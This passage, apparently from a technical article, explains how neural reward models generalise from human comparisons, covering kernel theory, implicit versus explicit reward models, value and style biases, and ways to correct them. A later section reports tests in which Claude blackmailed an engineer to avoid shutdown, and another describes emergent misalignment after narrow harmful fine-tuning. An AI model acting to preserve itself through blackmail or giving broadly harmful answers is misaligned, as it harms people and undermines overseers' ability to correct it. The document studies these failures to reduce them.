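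For language models, researchers often avoid the problem by considering only the last layer. The reward is then a weighted sum of features that the rest of the network computes, so methods for linear models apply. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes choosing pairs of answers that maximise the determinant of the matrix

Σ p(1 − p)(φ − φ′)(φ − φ′)ᵀ

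where φ and φ′ are the features of the two answers and p is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first. The determinant is large when the model is unsure about the answers and the pairs differ in many different ways. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) tested two classical design methods of this general kind and found that they performed as well as or better than other ways of choosing pairs, across several models and datasets. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) adds a guarantee on how many labels a new selection rule needs, which depends on the particular problem.

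These methods can only choose pairs that differ in the network's features. If two answers differ in a way that matters to the person but have almost the same features, φ − φ′ is close to zero and the pair adds almost nothing to the determinant. The person would seldom see that pair, just as the robot with no feature for consent would never ask about the drill.

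## How a neural reward model spreads one comparison to other answers

The reward model behind a chatbot is usually a neural network that learns from people's comparisons to score answers. Its prior comes from its architecture, initial weights and training procedure, rather than from a kernel and length scale that someone chose. Researchers can write this prior out exactly only for very simple networks.

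### Two priors in one small network

Consider a network with one input x, one layer of hidden units and one output:

f(x) = Σ cᵢ max(0, aᵢx − bᵢ)

Each hidden unit adds a ramp that starts at x = bᵢ/aᵢ, so the function consists of straight segments that meet at these points, called knots. With thousands of units, the function can look like a smooth curve, and infinitely many settings of the weights fit a handful of labels. Gradient descent reaches one of these settings by repeatedly moving every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

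Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, describe two extremes. In the kernel regime, the knots hardly move and training changes only the weights cᵢ, so fitting the labels is ordinary kernel regression. If the initial knots are evenly spread, the result is a cubic spline, the least-bending curve from the mug example. In the adaptive regime, the knots gather at the labelled points, so the network joins the labels with nearly straight segments. If neither function bends after the last label in the mug example, the spline predicts −1.5 above the person's head and the adaptive network predicts −1.

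The regime depends on the balance between the two layers. Williams and colleagues prove that cᵢ² − aᵢ² − bᵢ² stays constant for each unit if the training steps are very small. A large negative value leads to the kernel regime and a large positive value to the adaptive one. Suppose a unit has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. Changing the weights to a = 10 and c = 0.1, or to a = 0.1 and c = 10, leaves its ramp the same but moves the constant from 0 to about −100 or +100. Two networks can therefore compute the same function before training and fit the same labels afterwards, yet give different values between the labelled points.

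*Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) measured this by varying α, the scale of the first layer's weights relative to the second's. The table shows the average distance between the trained network and each kind of curve, for random labels and evenly distributed initial weights.

| Scale α | Distance from straight segments | Distance from natural cubic spline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.251 | 0.326 |
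| 3 | 0.030 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.159 | 0.030 |

At the smallest scale, the network matched neither curve. With He initialisation, a common default that places most knots near zero, it never closely matched straight segments.

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) shows that almost any model also enters the kernel regime if its initial output is close to zero and the designer multiplies its output by a large enough number. Tiny changes to the weights are then enough to fit the labels, so the kernel barely changes during training. Earlier work reviewed in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum between the two regimes.

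Even the random numbers that set the initial weights affect the prior. Jin and Montúfar (2020) prove in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* that, in the kernel regime, a network with n hidden units ends up within about 1/√n of the function that fits the labels with the least bending relative to the network's initial function. The initial distribution determines how heavily bending is penalized at each x. A uniform distribution can make the penalty equal everywhere, which gives the natural cubic spline. With a normal distribution of variance 1, the penalty is proportional to (1 + x²)², so bending at x = 2 is penalized 25 times as heavily as at x = 0. They also find that stopping training early acts like a smoothness penalty whose weight is inversely proportional to the number of training steps.

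### The effect of one comparison

A reward model for a chatbot starts from a base model, a language model already trained to predict text. The base model turns a prompt and an answer, together written x, into a hidden state h(x), a list of often thousands of numbers. An explicit reward model adds a linear head, a list of weights u, and scores the answer as the dot product r(x) = ⟨u, h(x)⟩.

Suppose a person prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻, and the current gap between their scores is Δ = r(y⁺) − r(y⁻). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability of that choice is σ(Δ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If the hidden states stay frozen and only the head learns, one training step works as follows:

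1. The loss is −ln σ(Δ), which is large if the model expected the other choice.
2. The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −σ(−Δ), and the derivative of Δ with respect to u is h(y⁺) − h(y⁻).
3. A gradient step of size η therefore adds ησ(−Δ)(h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)) to u.
4. The score of any answer x changes by

ησ(−Δ) ⟨h(x), h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)⟩

σ(−Δ) is the probability the model gave to the choice the person did not make. It is the same for every answer, so only the dot product determines how the comparison's effect varies across answers.

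If k(x, x') = ⟨h(x), h(x')⟩, the dot product equals k(x, y⁺) − k(x, y⁻), which has the same form as the Gaussian process's update after one comparison. This kernel is a by-product of pretraining the network to predict text, whereas the designer chose the Gaussian process's kernel. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) uses the same idea in its theory, where fitting a new output layer on frozen pretrained features is kernel regression.

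Real hidden states have no labelled coordinates, but suppose one had three: how candid an answer is about its uncertainty, how long it is, and whether it concerns medicine. A person compares two medical answers and chooses a long, candid one, (1, 0.8, 1), over a short one that hides its uncertainty, (0, 0.2, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (1, 0.6, 0).

| Other answer | Hidden state | Change in score, in units of ησ(−Δ) |
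|---|---|---|
| Short, candid legal answer | (1, 0.2, 0) | 1.12 |
| Long medical bluff | (0, 1, 1) | 0.60 |
| Short legal bluff | (0, 0.2, 0) | 0.12 |

The model applies the lesson about candour to legal questions because both answers in the comparison were medical, so their shared topic cancelled out. But the long bluff also gains more than half as much reward as the short, candid answer, even if the person did not care about length. The robot made the same mistake when it learned an unwanted lesson about vases. Comparing two answers of equal length would have avoided this.

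Like the earlier straight-line kernel, this one does not pull the scores of unusual answers back to a default. Doubling an answer's hidden state doubles the change in its score. If some head can rank all the training pairs correctly, longer training turns u towards the head with the smallest sum of squares that separates every pair by at least 1. The preference for small weights from the first section therefore reappears, even without a penalty for large ones.

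### Training the hidden states too

Developers often train the whole network, so the hidden states change as well. For a small step, the formula still holds if the gradient ∇r(x) replaces h(x):

ησ(−Δ) ⟨∇r(x), ∇r(y⁺) − ∇r(y⁻)⟩

The gradient lists how much the score of x would change with each weight in the network. The dot product of two gradients is called the neural tangent kernel. The weights in the head contribute the same amount to it as before. The weights inside the base model add a second part, which depends on the head. If the head starts at zero, this part is zero for the first step and appears only as the head grows. The kernel therefore changes at least a little during training.

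Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, examined whether such changes matter. They define fine-tuning as kernel-like when each step changes the output almost linearly and the gradients stay close to their values before fine-tuning. In experiments on 14 language tasks, fine-tuning often behaved this way when the researchers phrased the task as filling in a missing word. Their explanation is that a large pretrained model is already nearly right on a task phrased this way, so it has little to change. A model with a randomly initialised head cannot start out nearly right, however large it is. Explicit reward models usually start with such a head, so this theory does not show that they behave like kernels.

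Malladi and colleagues also show that the kernel depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Most language models are trained with Adam, whose early steps depend roughly on only the sign of each gradient component. In the example above, the difference (1, 0.6, 0) would become (1, 1, 0). The long bluff would then gain 1.0 and the short, candid answer 1.2, so the accidental lesson about length would be almost as strong as the intended one about candour.

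A designer can encourage kernel behaviour by adding a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values, as Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) do in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. Their bound on how far the weights move grows steadily with training time without the penalty, but levels off with it. The penalty keeps the model closer to its kernel approximation, though too strong a penalty can stop the model from learning the task. The paper's proofs use squared errors on numerical labels, so they do not directly cover comparisons.

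How far hidden states move also depends on the kind of training. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compared language models before and after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left their internal features nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, changed them substantially more. These models write answers rather than score them, but training a reward model is also supervised learning, so its hidden states may also move.

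### Explicit and implicit reward models

A language model can also score answers without a new head. An implicit reward model uses the probabilities that the language model itself assigns:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here x is the prompt alone and y is the answer. The current model gives the answer a probability of π(y | x), and π_ref is usually the same model before training. The number β scales the reward. An answer scores well if training has made it more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train chatbots on comparisons without a separate reward model, produces a reward of this kind.

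The two types of reward model can share the same base model, comparisons and loss but still generalise differently. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. They first analyse the case where the hidden states are frozen and each answer is a single token.

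Suppose a person prefers "Yes" to "No". The language model has a separate list of weights for each token and scores a token by the dot product of its list with the hidden state of the prompt. The loss depends on the difference between the scores of "Yes" and "No", so training changes only those two lists. The lists for "Sure" and "Nope" don't change, so the implicit rewards of these two words stay equal. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50%, however good the hidden states are. An explicit reward model computes a hidden state from the prompt and answer together, then scores that. If "Sure" has a hidden state like that of "Yes", its score rises too.

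With longer answers, an implicit model can even learn the opposite lesson. The researchers use the model's probabilities to derive a coefficient for the effect of one token on another. If, in a given position, the model gives "Yes" and "Sure" a probability of 0.4 each and a third word 0.2, a "Yes" in the chosen answer has a coefficient of +0.56 on a "Yes" in another answer, but −0.44 on a "Sure". Because the two words compete for the same probability, a lesson in favour of one tends to count more strongly against the other when they are easier to interchange.

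Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, which they always marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. They then trained explicit and implicit reward models built from four small language models, this time updating all the weights. Both types ranked the original answers perfectly. When they reworded the answers, the explicit models still ranked 100% correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had learned to prefer reworded disagreement to reworded agreement.

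A more realistic test used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on either general chat or mathematics, then measured how often the models ranked two answers correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat answers, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
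| Mathematics | New answers from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models did much better with new wording. They also did better on new chat answers, which Razin and colleagues attribute to these answers resembling the training answers in meaning but not in wording. The implicit models' ten-point advantage on mathematics and code is harder to explain, and the researchers leave it open. That advantage disappeared when the training and test subjects were swapped, with both types close to guessing. The evidence favours an explicit model if a system mainly has to recognise familiar values in new words, but it does not show which type is better when the subject changes.

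Razin and colleagues tested another explanation for the gap, that an implicit model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They found that a model can learn to judge answers that it cannot write. Their test used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model never produced a correct route, but it distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model.

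Recent benchmark results support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, reports average scores for two models built on Llama 3.1 8B: 64.7 for an explicit reward model and 55.4 for an implicit one. Different teams trained the two models, so their training data may account for some of the difference.

### Comparisons as links in a graph

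The one-step formula gives the effect of a single comparison. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of how a whole dataset of comparisons affects the rewards of answers that nobody has labelled. Their graph has a node for every possible answer and two kinds of link. A preference link joins two answers that a person has compared. An inductive-bias link joins two answers whose rewards are related by the model's prior assumptions, for example because the pretrained model represents them as similar in meaning.

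Suppose two answers have no labels, but each resembles one of two answers that a person has compared. The model can then compare the unlabelled answers along a path made of an inductive-bias link, a preference link and another inductive-bias link. The variances of the links add up, so if they are 0.5, 3 and 0.5, the difference between the two rewards has a variance of 4. Qiu and colleagues call this total variance the inference distance. Better pretraining reduces the variance of the first and last links, and less noisy human judgements reduce the variance of the middle one.

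The usual way to collect answers for people to compare is to have a language model write each one independently. In a tree-structured dataset, answers share a beginning and then branch, so many pairs differ only in their later parts. Qiu and colleagues' theory predicts that the tree reduces average uncertainty more than independent answers do when the task is very diverse and the inductive-bias links remain uncertain, as they expect with limited data. Independent answers do better on such diverse tasks when those links are nearly certain, and in the other cases the two are equally good. The tree's predicted advantage is modest, a factor of about 1.4, ignoring constants, with 20,000 comparisons and a middling value for the diversity of the task.

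The researchers tested this on conversation, school mathematics and dialogue summaries, with about 20,000 comparisons per task for each structure. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in place of people, and it also judged the answers of chatbots trained with the resulting reward models. The chatbot from the tree-structured data won 74% of the time on conversation, 63% on mathematics and 58% on summaries. A check against ground-truth labels led to the same conclusion. Annotators also had less to read on average, because they could skip the shared beginnings.

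This is good evidence for tree-structured comparisons but only indirect evidence for the graph. Qiu and colleagues did not measure the inductive-bias links of any real model, and they assume that a trained reward model draws the best possible inferences from its graph. The one-step formula also suggests that when two answers share a beginning, more of their hidden states may cancel out in h(y⁺) − h(y⁻), leaving fewer accidental differences such as length or topic, which could explain the result without the graph.

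Qiu and colleagues also say that their results carry over to DPO, but experiments by Razin and colleagues give reason for caution. "Yes" and "Sure" may be neighbours in an explicit reward model's graph, while in an implicit model, such as the one DPO trains, raising the reward for one can lower the reward for the other. The same comparisons can therefore have different effects, and anyone applying the theory to DPO would need to work out the links between answers separately.

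### Where the kernel picture stops

A model with a fixed kernel cannot add a missing feature, and it needs many comparisons to learn about a feature that barely affects its hidden states. Chizat and colleagues found that image-recognition networks lost accuracy when forced into the kernel regime, and in some cases did no better than classical linear methods. They conclude that kernel behaviour is unlikely to explain why neural networks succeed on difficult problems.

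*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that does learn a new feature. The true reward depends on a single hidden direction among many inputs. Training first turns the network's first-layer weights towards that direction, then freezes them and fits the output weights. Emphasising high-reward examples can make the direction easier to find, but if the emphasis is too strong early on, the network fits a few misleading examples before it finds the direction. The analysis assumes numerical scores and normally distributed inputs, so it shows how feature learning can work, but not how many comparisons a chatbot needs.

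Higuchi and colleagues also point out that a small average error in a reward model does not guarantee good behaviour from the chatbot trained on it. A standard training goal makes the chatbot produce each answer with a probability proportional to

π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β)

where β now controls how closely the chatbot stays to its starting point. Suppose every answer deserves a score of 0, but the reward model gives a score of 3 to 1% of them. Its mean squared error is only 0.09. With β = 1, these answers make up 17% of what the trained chatbot writes, and with β = 0.5 they make up 80%. A test set of answers from the original model would contain about one of them in every hundred.

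## What language models do where human labels are missing

Two reward models can learn from the same comparisons and still score a new answer differently, because their base models turn answers into different hidden states. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in ten leading models from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3.

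### One-word answers from ten reward models

The researchers had each reward model score many possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They took the answers from word lists that psychologists use to study values. One list has words about agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). The question had 54 versions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

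When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed, so the Gemma models probably do not simply give communion words high scores whatever the question. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Gemma model included five about communion and none about agency, while those for a Llama model included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

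A second list, covering five moral concerns, gave less clear results. When asked for the best thing, Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference had the same direction for both questions, so it may have more to do with the words than with any value.

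Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in language models that had not yet been trained to score answers. It appeared in the word probabilities of a small Gemma and a small Llama model, in both the pretrained and chat versions.

They also compared the two families word by word, using the log ratio from the implicit reward formula. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, the ratio is ln(q/p). On its own, this ratio is largest for junk words that neither model would write, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

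½(p + q)(ln q − ln p)

If p is 0.2 and q is 0.5, the log ratio is 0.9 and the weighted score is 0.32. A junk word with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶ has a log ratio of 13.8 but a weighted score of only 0.000007. Among more than 85,000 words and word pieces scored for the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 chat model with a Llama 3 chat model, and the difference mostly grew with model size.

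### How many comparisons close the gap

The ten reward models came from several developers with different training methods, so to isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues used identical settings to train their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They used either about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 from the Unified Feedback dataset.

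With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints and then stayed about the same until training ended at step 9,578. The models had moved towards each other, with "choice" rising and "neighbors" falling in the Gemma model's ranking, while "families" rose and "accuracy" fell in the Llama model's.

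Training longer on the same comparisons did not close the gap between these two base models, but training on a larger set of comparisons helped. Christian and colleagues estimate that reducing the gap takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. The choice of dataset made little difference.

Training on 100,000 comparisons is not always enough to close the gap between reward models built on different base models. In another experiment, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did. Its gap with Llama did not narrow during training on Skywork, and remained after training on 106,000 comparisons from the other dataset. The researchers also found a large gap between Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method preserves the base model's ability to write text, and may have preserved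 its values as well.

These results are easier to reconcile if labels change only the values they give evidence about. Most comparisons of chatbot answers probably provide little evidence about whether love is better than freedom, so it may take 100,000 of them to include enough relevant ones. A much smaller set that dealt directly with relationships and independence might work just as well, but Christian and colleagues did not test this. They also note that they tracked only two kinds of value during training, and that correcting many at once may take more data.

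If the gap closed, the choice between these two base models would no longer matter much for these words. The reward models could still disagree with people, because both could be wrong in the same way.

The single-word test is also limited because people rarely ask a chatbot for one-word answers, and because different models divide text into different pieces, which makes them harder to compare. Christian and colleagues note that they had earlier found similar patterns in answers of up to about nine word pieces. Those answers came from a search for the highest possible score, so they may not resemble what a chatbot would write. They did not train chatbots on their reward models, so it is unclear how much of the difference would reach users.

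The kernel account explains why the same comparisons affect base models differently, but not why a reward model should favour words to which its base model assigns high probability, since a new linear head has usually replaced the layer that outputs word probabilities. Perhaps probable answers have hidden states similar to those of good answers. Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism to later research.

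### Reward models that differ only in their random seed

An older experiment shows that even base models from the same company can produce different values. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

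On familiar data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models disagreed much more about which of many new answers was best, because the labels had not determined those answers' scores. Given 16 answers, two models with different pretraining seeds scored different ones highest more than half the time, both for summaries and for a helpful assistant's replies. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, and disagreement grew when the researchers trained a language model to earn a high reward.

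An obvious remedy is to combine several reward models in an ensemble and use their average score. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by generating several summaries and keeping the one with the highest score. A larger reward model then judged how often it beat a summary from the original system:

| Reward used to pick the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining seed | 87.3% |
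| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Ensembles helped less when all their members made the same mistake. After an assistant was trained with an ensemble's reward, about half of its replies contained lists. In the human comparisons, about 8% of replies did, and lists were about as common among rejected replies as among preferred ones. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which reduces the risk of errors.

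Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble measures disagreement between its members, not distance from the labels. The members can all extend the same trend to inputs far from the labels, and the ensemble then shows no uncertainty, just as the straight-line kernel showed none.

Later results from Christian and colleagues suggest a further problem, because differences between model families, unlike the quirks of a random seed, persist across versions and sizes. An ensemble of only Llama models would probably share their preference for agency, however many seeds it included. Adding a Gemma model would bring in a different prior, but adding a Qwen model to a Gemma ensemble might only strengthen the preference for communion.

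### Length, structure and jargon

Reward models also favour certain styles of writing. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers so that two versions of each differed mainly in one feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared their majority verdict with the choices of four reward models trained on Skywork data.

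On average, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of the pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for structure, because people liked structured answers too. A strong preference for a style is therefore not always an error.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training comparisons to find out where the preferences came from. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4%. The researchers conclude that reward models can amplify small patterns in their training data.

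This amplification may be partly a product of the test. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 54.4% corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.18. But if two answers differ in almost nothing except jargon, that small difference decides which scores higher. The test counts only which answer wins, not by how much, so it can make a weak preference look strong. A chatbot trained to maximise the reward could still exploit the preference, however.

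The evidence on length points more towards the prior. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, report that the preferred answers in the Skywork data are on average 84 tokens shorter than the rejected ones. A standard reward model trained on these data still gave longer answers higher scores on a separate benchmark, with a correlation of 0.53. The labels do not seem to have taught it that longer is better, at least on average. The base model may represent long answers much like thorough ones, so that training that rewards thoroughness also rewards length. Alternatively, the better answers in the benchmark may happen to be longer.

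### Removing a known bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with new comparisons. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and trained the models to prefer the other answer. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
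|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The method made things worse for structure and flattery, where the models had not favoured the feature more than people did. This may be because only the worse answer in every new pair has the feature, so the model learns to penalise the feature when it should only stop rewarding it. Adding pairs in which the better answer has the feature might prevent this.

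Li and colleagues instead change the reward model's hidden states. They train a second, small network to predict from these states which of two answers has the feature, for example which is longer. They then penalise the reward model for hidden states that make this easy to predict. For lists and bold text, they first created the bias by adding misleading comparisons, about 2% of the training data. For flattery, they added "Yes, you are right." to some answers, more often to the preferred ones.

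| Bias | Measure | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | How often it wins (ideally 50%) | 89.0% | 51.2% |
| Lists | How often they win (ideally 50%) | 92.5% | 52.0% |
| Flattery | Accuracy when the worse answer flatters | 82.6% | 88.6% |
| Length | Correlation with reward | 0.533 | 0.468 |

The method almost eliminated the two format biases but only slightly reduced the length bias. One reason may be that the format biases came from a few bad labels. When Li and colleagues trained a standard model without the format-biased examples, it had almost no format bias either, though it did worse on general tests. The length bias doesn't seem to come from a particular set of bad labels, so there may be no similar examples to remove. Some link between length and reward may also be appropriate, because a complete answer often takes more words.

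Correcting two biases at once is harder than correcting one. When Li and colleagues penalised length and flattery together, accuracy on the flattery test was 84.4%, compared with 88.6% when they penalised flattery alone.

Both methods work only on biases that someone has already identified. Neither would have found the difference between "Love" and "Freedom" unless a researcher had thought to look for it.

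### Training on cases like the test

Developers also train language models on examples of good behaviour, without a reward model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how well such training carries over to new situations at Anthropic, Claude's developer. In fictional tests, Claude acted as an agent with a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one test, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

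Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests let the models use tools and act on their own. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Similarly, a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean far from any label.

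If this is right, changing what the model learns about AIs in general should change its behaviour in the tests. The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In Gaussian process terms, the training changed the prior mean without adding labels near the test.

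They also compared two kinds of training example. In the first, which closely resembled the tests, the model faced a temptation and resisted it. In the second, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. For each kind, they tried answers of different quality. The better answers to the temptations explained the model's ethical reasoning, and the better advice went through a final rewrite to bring it closer to the constitution. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three tests.

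| Training examples | Weaker answers | Better answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cases like the test | 15% | 3%, or about 1% with more data |
| Advice to users | 19% | About 1% |

Better answers made a large difference for both kinds of example. About 3 million tokens of advice matched the result of 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The advice also generalised better. The model trained on it did best on a broader audit, while training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like cases.

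A kernel based on surface similarity would predict the opposite, because the test-like cases were much closer to the test and should have had more effect per example. A kernel could fit the result only if it treated two situations as similar when the same reasons applied to both, and nobody measured such a kernel before the experiment. Similarity also explains only part of the result, since the table shows that weaker answers had little effect in either kind of situation.

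In one variant, Kutasov and colleagues used the preference model from Claude's ordinary training to select which test-like examples to keep. This gave worse results than using a language model that simply checked whether the assistant had resisted the temptation. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated about good behaviour in this setting. If so, this reward model gave wrong scores where it had too few labels.

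Varying the training situations also helped. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety chats, Claude improved faster on the agent tests, even though the tools were of no use in those chats. This is probably because the presence of tools no longer distinguished the tests from the training data.

These are one company's results on its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why several of the methods work.

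### Predicting where harmful training spreads

Fine-tuning a chat model on narrow examples of bad behaviour, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) investigates why it affects some questions much more than others. One model's average harmlessness score for a question about making money quickly fell from 100 to 74 out of 100 after training on insecure code. Its score for a question about a dinner party, asked in the same format, was still 99.

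Before the harmful training, the researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers computed inside the network, as it read each test question. They used these to predict how harmless its answers would be after the training. The predictions accounted for 22% to 52% of the variation between questions, and in most cases for less than half.

A second analysis is closer to the kernel account. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each test question's activations overlapped with those of the training questions, then compared how the activations of both changed during training. Questions with more overlap changed in more similar ways, which is the general pattern a kernel predicts. In a middle layer, overlap explained 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, overlap explained only 26%.

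However, neither analysis shows that overlap determines where harm appears. The first predicted harmfulness but did not use the training questions, so it may have picked out questions that are easy to answer harmfully after almost any bad training. The second measured changes in activations, not in how harmful the answers were. The activation analyses also covered only two closely related models.

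The results give limited support to the idea that a model falls back on its pretraining. If it did so completely, the questions it answered most harmfully after narrow training would be the ones the original pretrained model answered most harmfully. The average correlation between the two sets of harmfulness scores was only about 0.3.

Adjusting the training schedule did not prevent harmful answers from spreading beyond the narrow training data. Zhang and colleagues looked for a training run that had learned the narrow data at least as well as another but gave less harmful answers elsewhere. On 320 questions about harm, the largest advantage they found was about 2 points out of 100.

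*Understanding emergent misalignment via feature superposition geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of emergent misalignment. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, but only if the features' directions overlap. Suppose the directions for "risky financial advice" and "harmful advice in general" both have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3. Training that moves the activations by 1 along the first direction also moves them by 0.3 along the second. Zhang and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that training data share a geometric space with a harmful direction, which pushes the model's answers that way.

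This is essentially the kernel account applied to features, and a dot product again determines how far a lesson spreads. A designer who sets a kernel's length scale can see how far a lesson will reach, but the overlaps in a language model come from pretraining, so someone has to measure them.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, which should be mostly good answers. This caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the lowest-voted answers did. Overlap with harmful features does not easily explain this result. One possible cause is catastrophic forgetting, where new training overwrites what a network learned earlier, including its safety training. Kernel ridge regression avoids this problem because every label stays in its prediction formula. A language model trained in stages keeps only its current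 weights, so a developer who trains it on new examples may also have to repeat the old ones.

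## Checking whether a learned value came from the person or the prior

A robot that keeps a cup away from a laptop may have got that preference from the person's labels or from the prior, and its behaviour looks the same either way. A designer can test this by changing the prior and keeping the labels the same. If the preference stays the same under every reasonable prior, the labels determine it. If it changes, the prior supplied at least part of it.

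### Refitting under several priors

The check has five steps:

1. Keep the labels fixed and fit the reward function again under several priors. With a kernel, these can be different length scales, degrees of smoothness, feature lists and default values. With a chatbot's reward model, they should include base models from different companies.
2. Find the situations where the fits disagree about which action is better.
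3. Give more weight to the situations that the system will reach once it optimises the reward. The designer can plan a path, or train a chatbot, under each fit and record where it goes.
4. Ask the person for labels where the weighted disagreement is largest.
5. Refit with the new labels, and repeat until the remaining disagreements no longer affect an important choice.

In the earlier detour example, a person scored one position −1, and the robot could pass nearby or take a safe detour worth −0.5. The table compares two length scales, with no label noise.

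| Distance of the route from the marked position | Length scale 0.5 | Length scale 1 | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | Both detour |
| 0.5 | −0.607 | −0.882 | Both detour |
| 1 | −0.135 | −0.607 | Only the second detours |
| 1.5 | −0.011 | −0.325 | Both keep the route |

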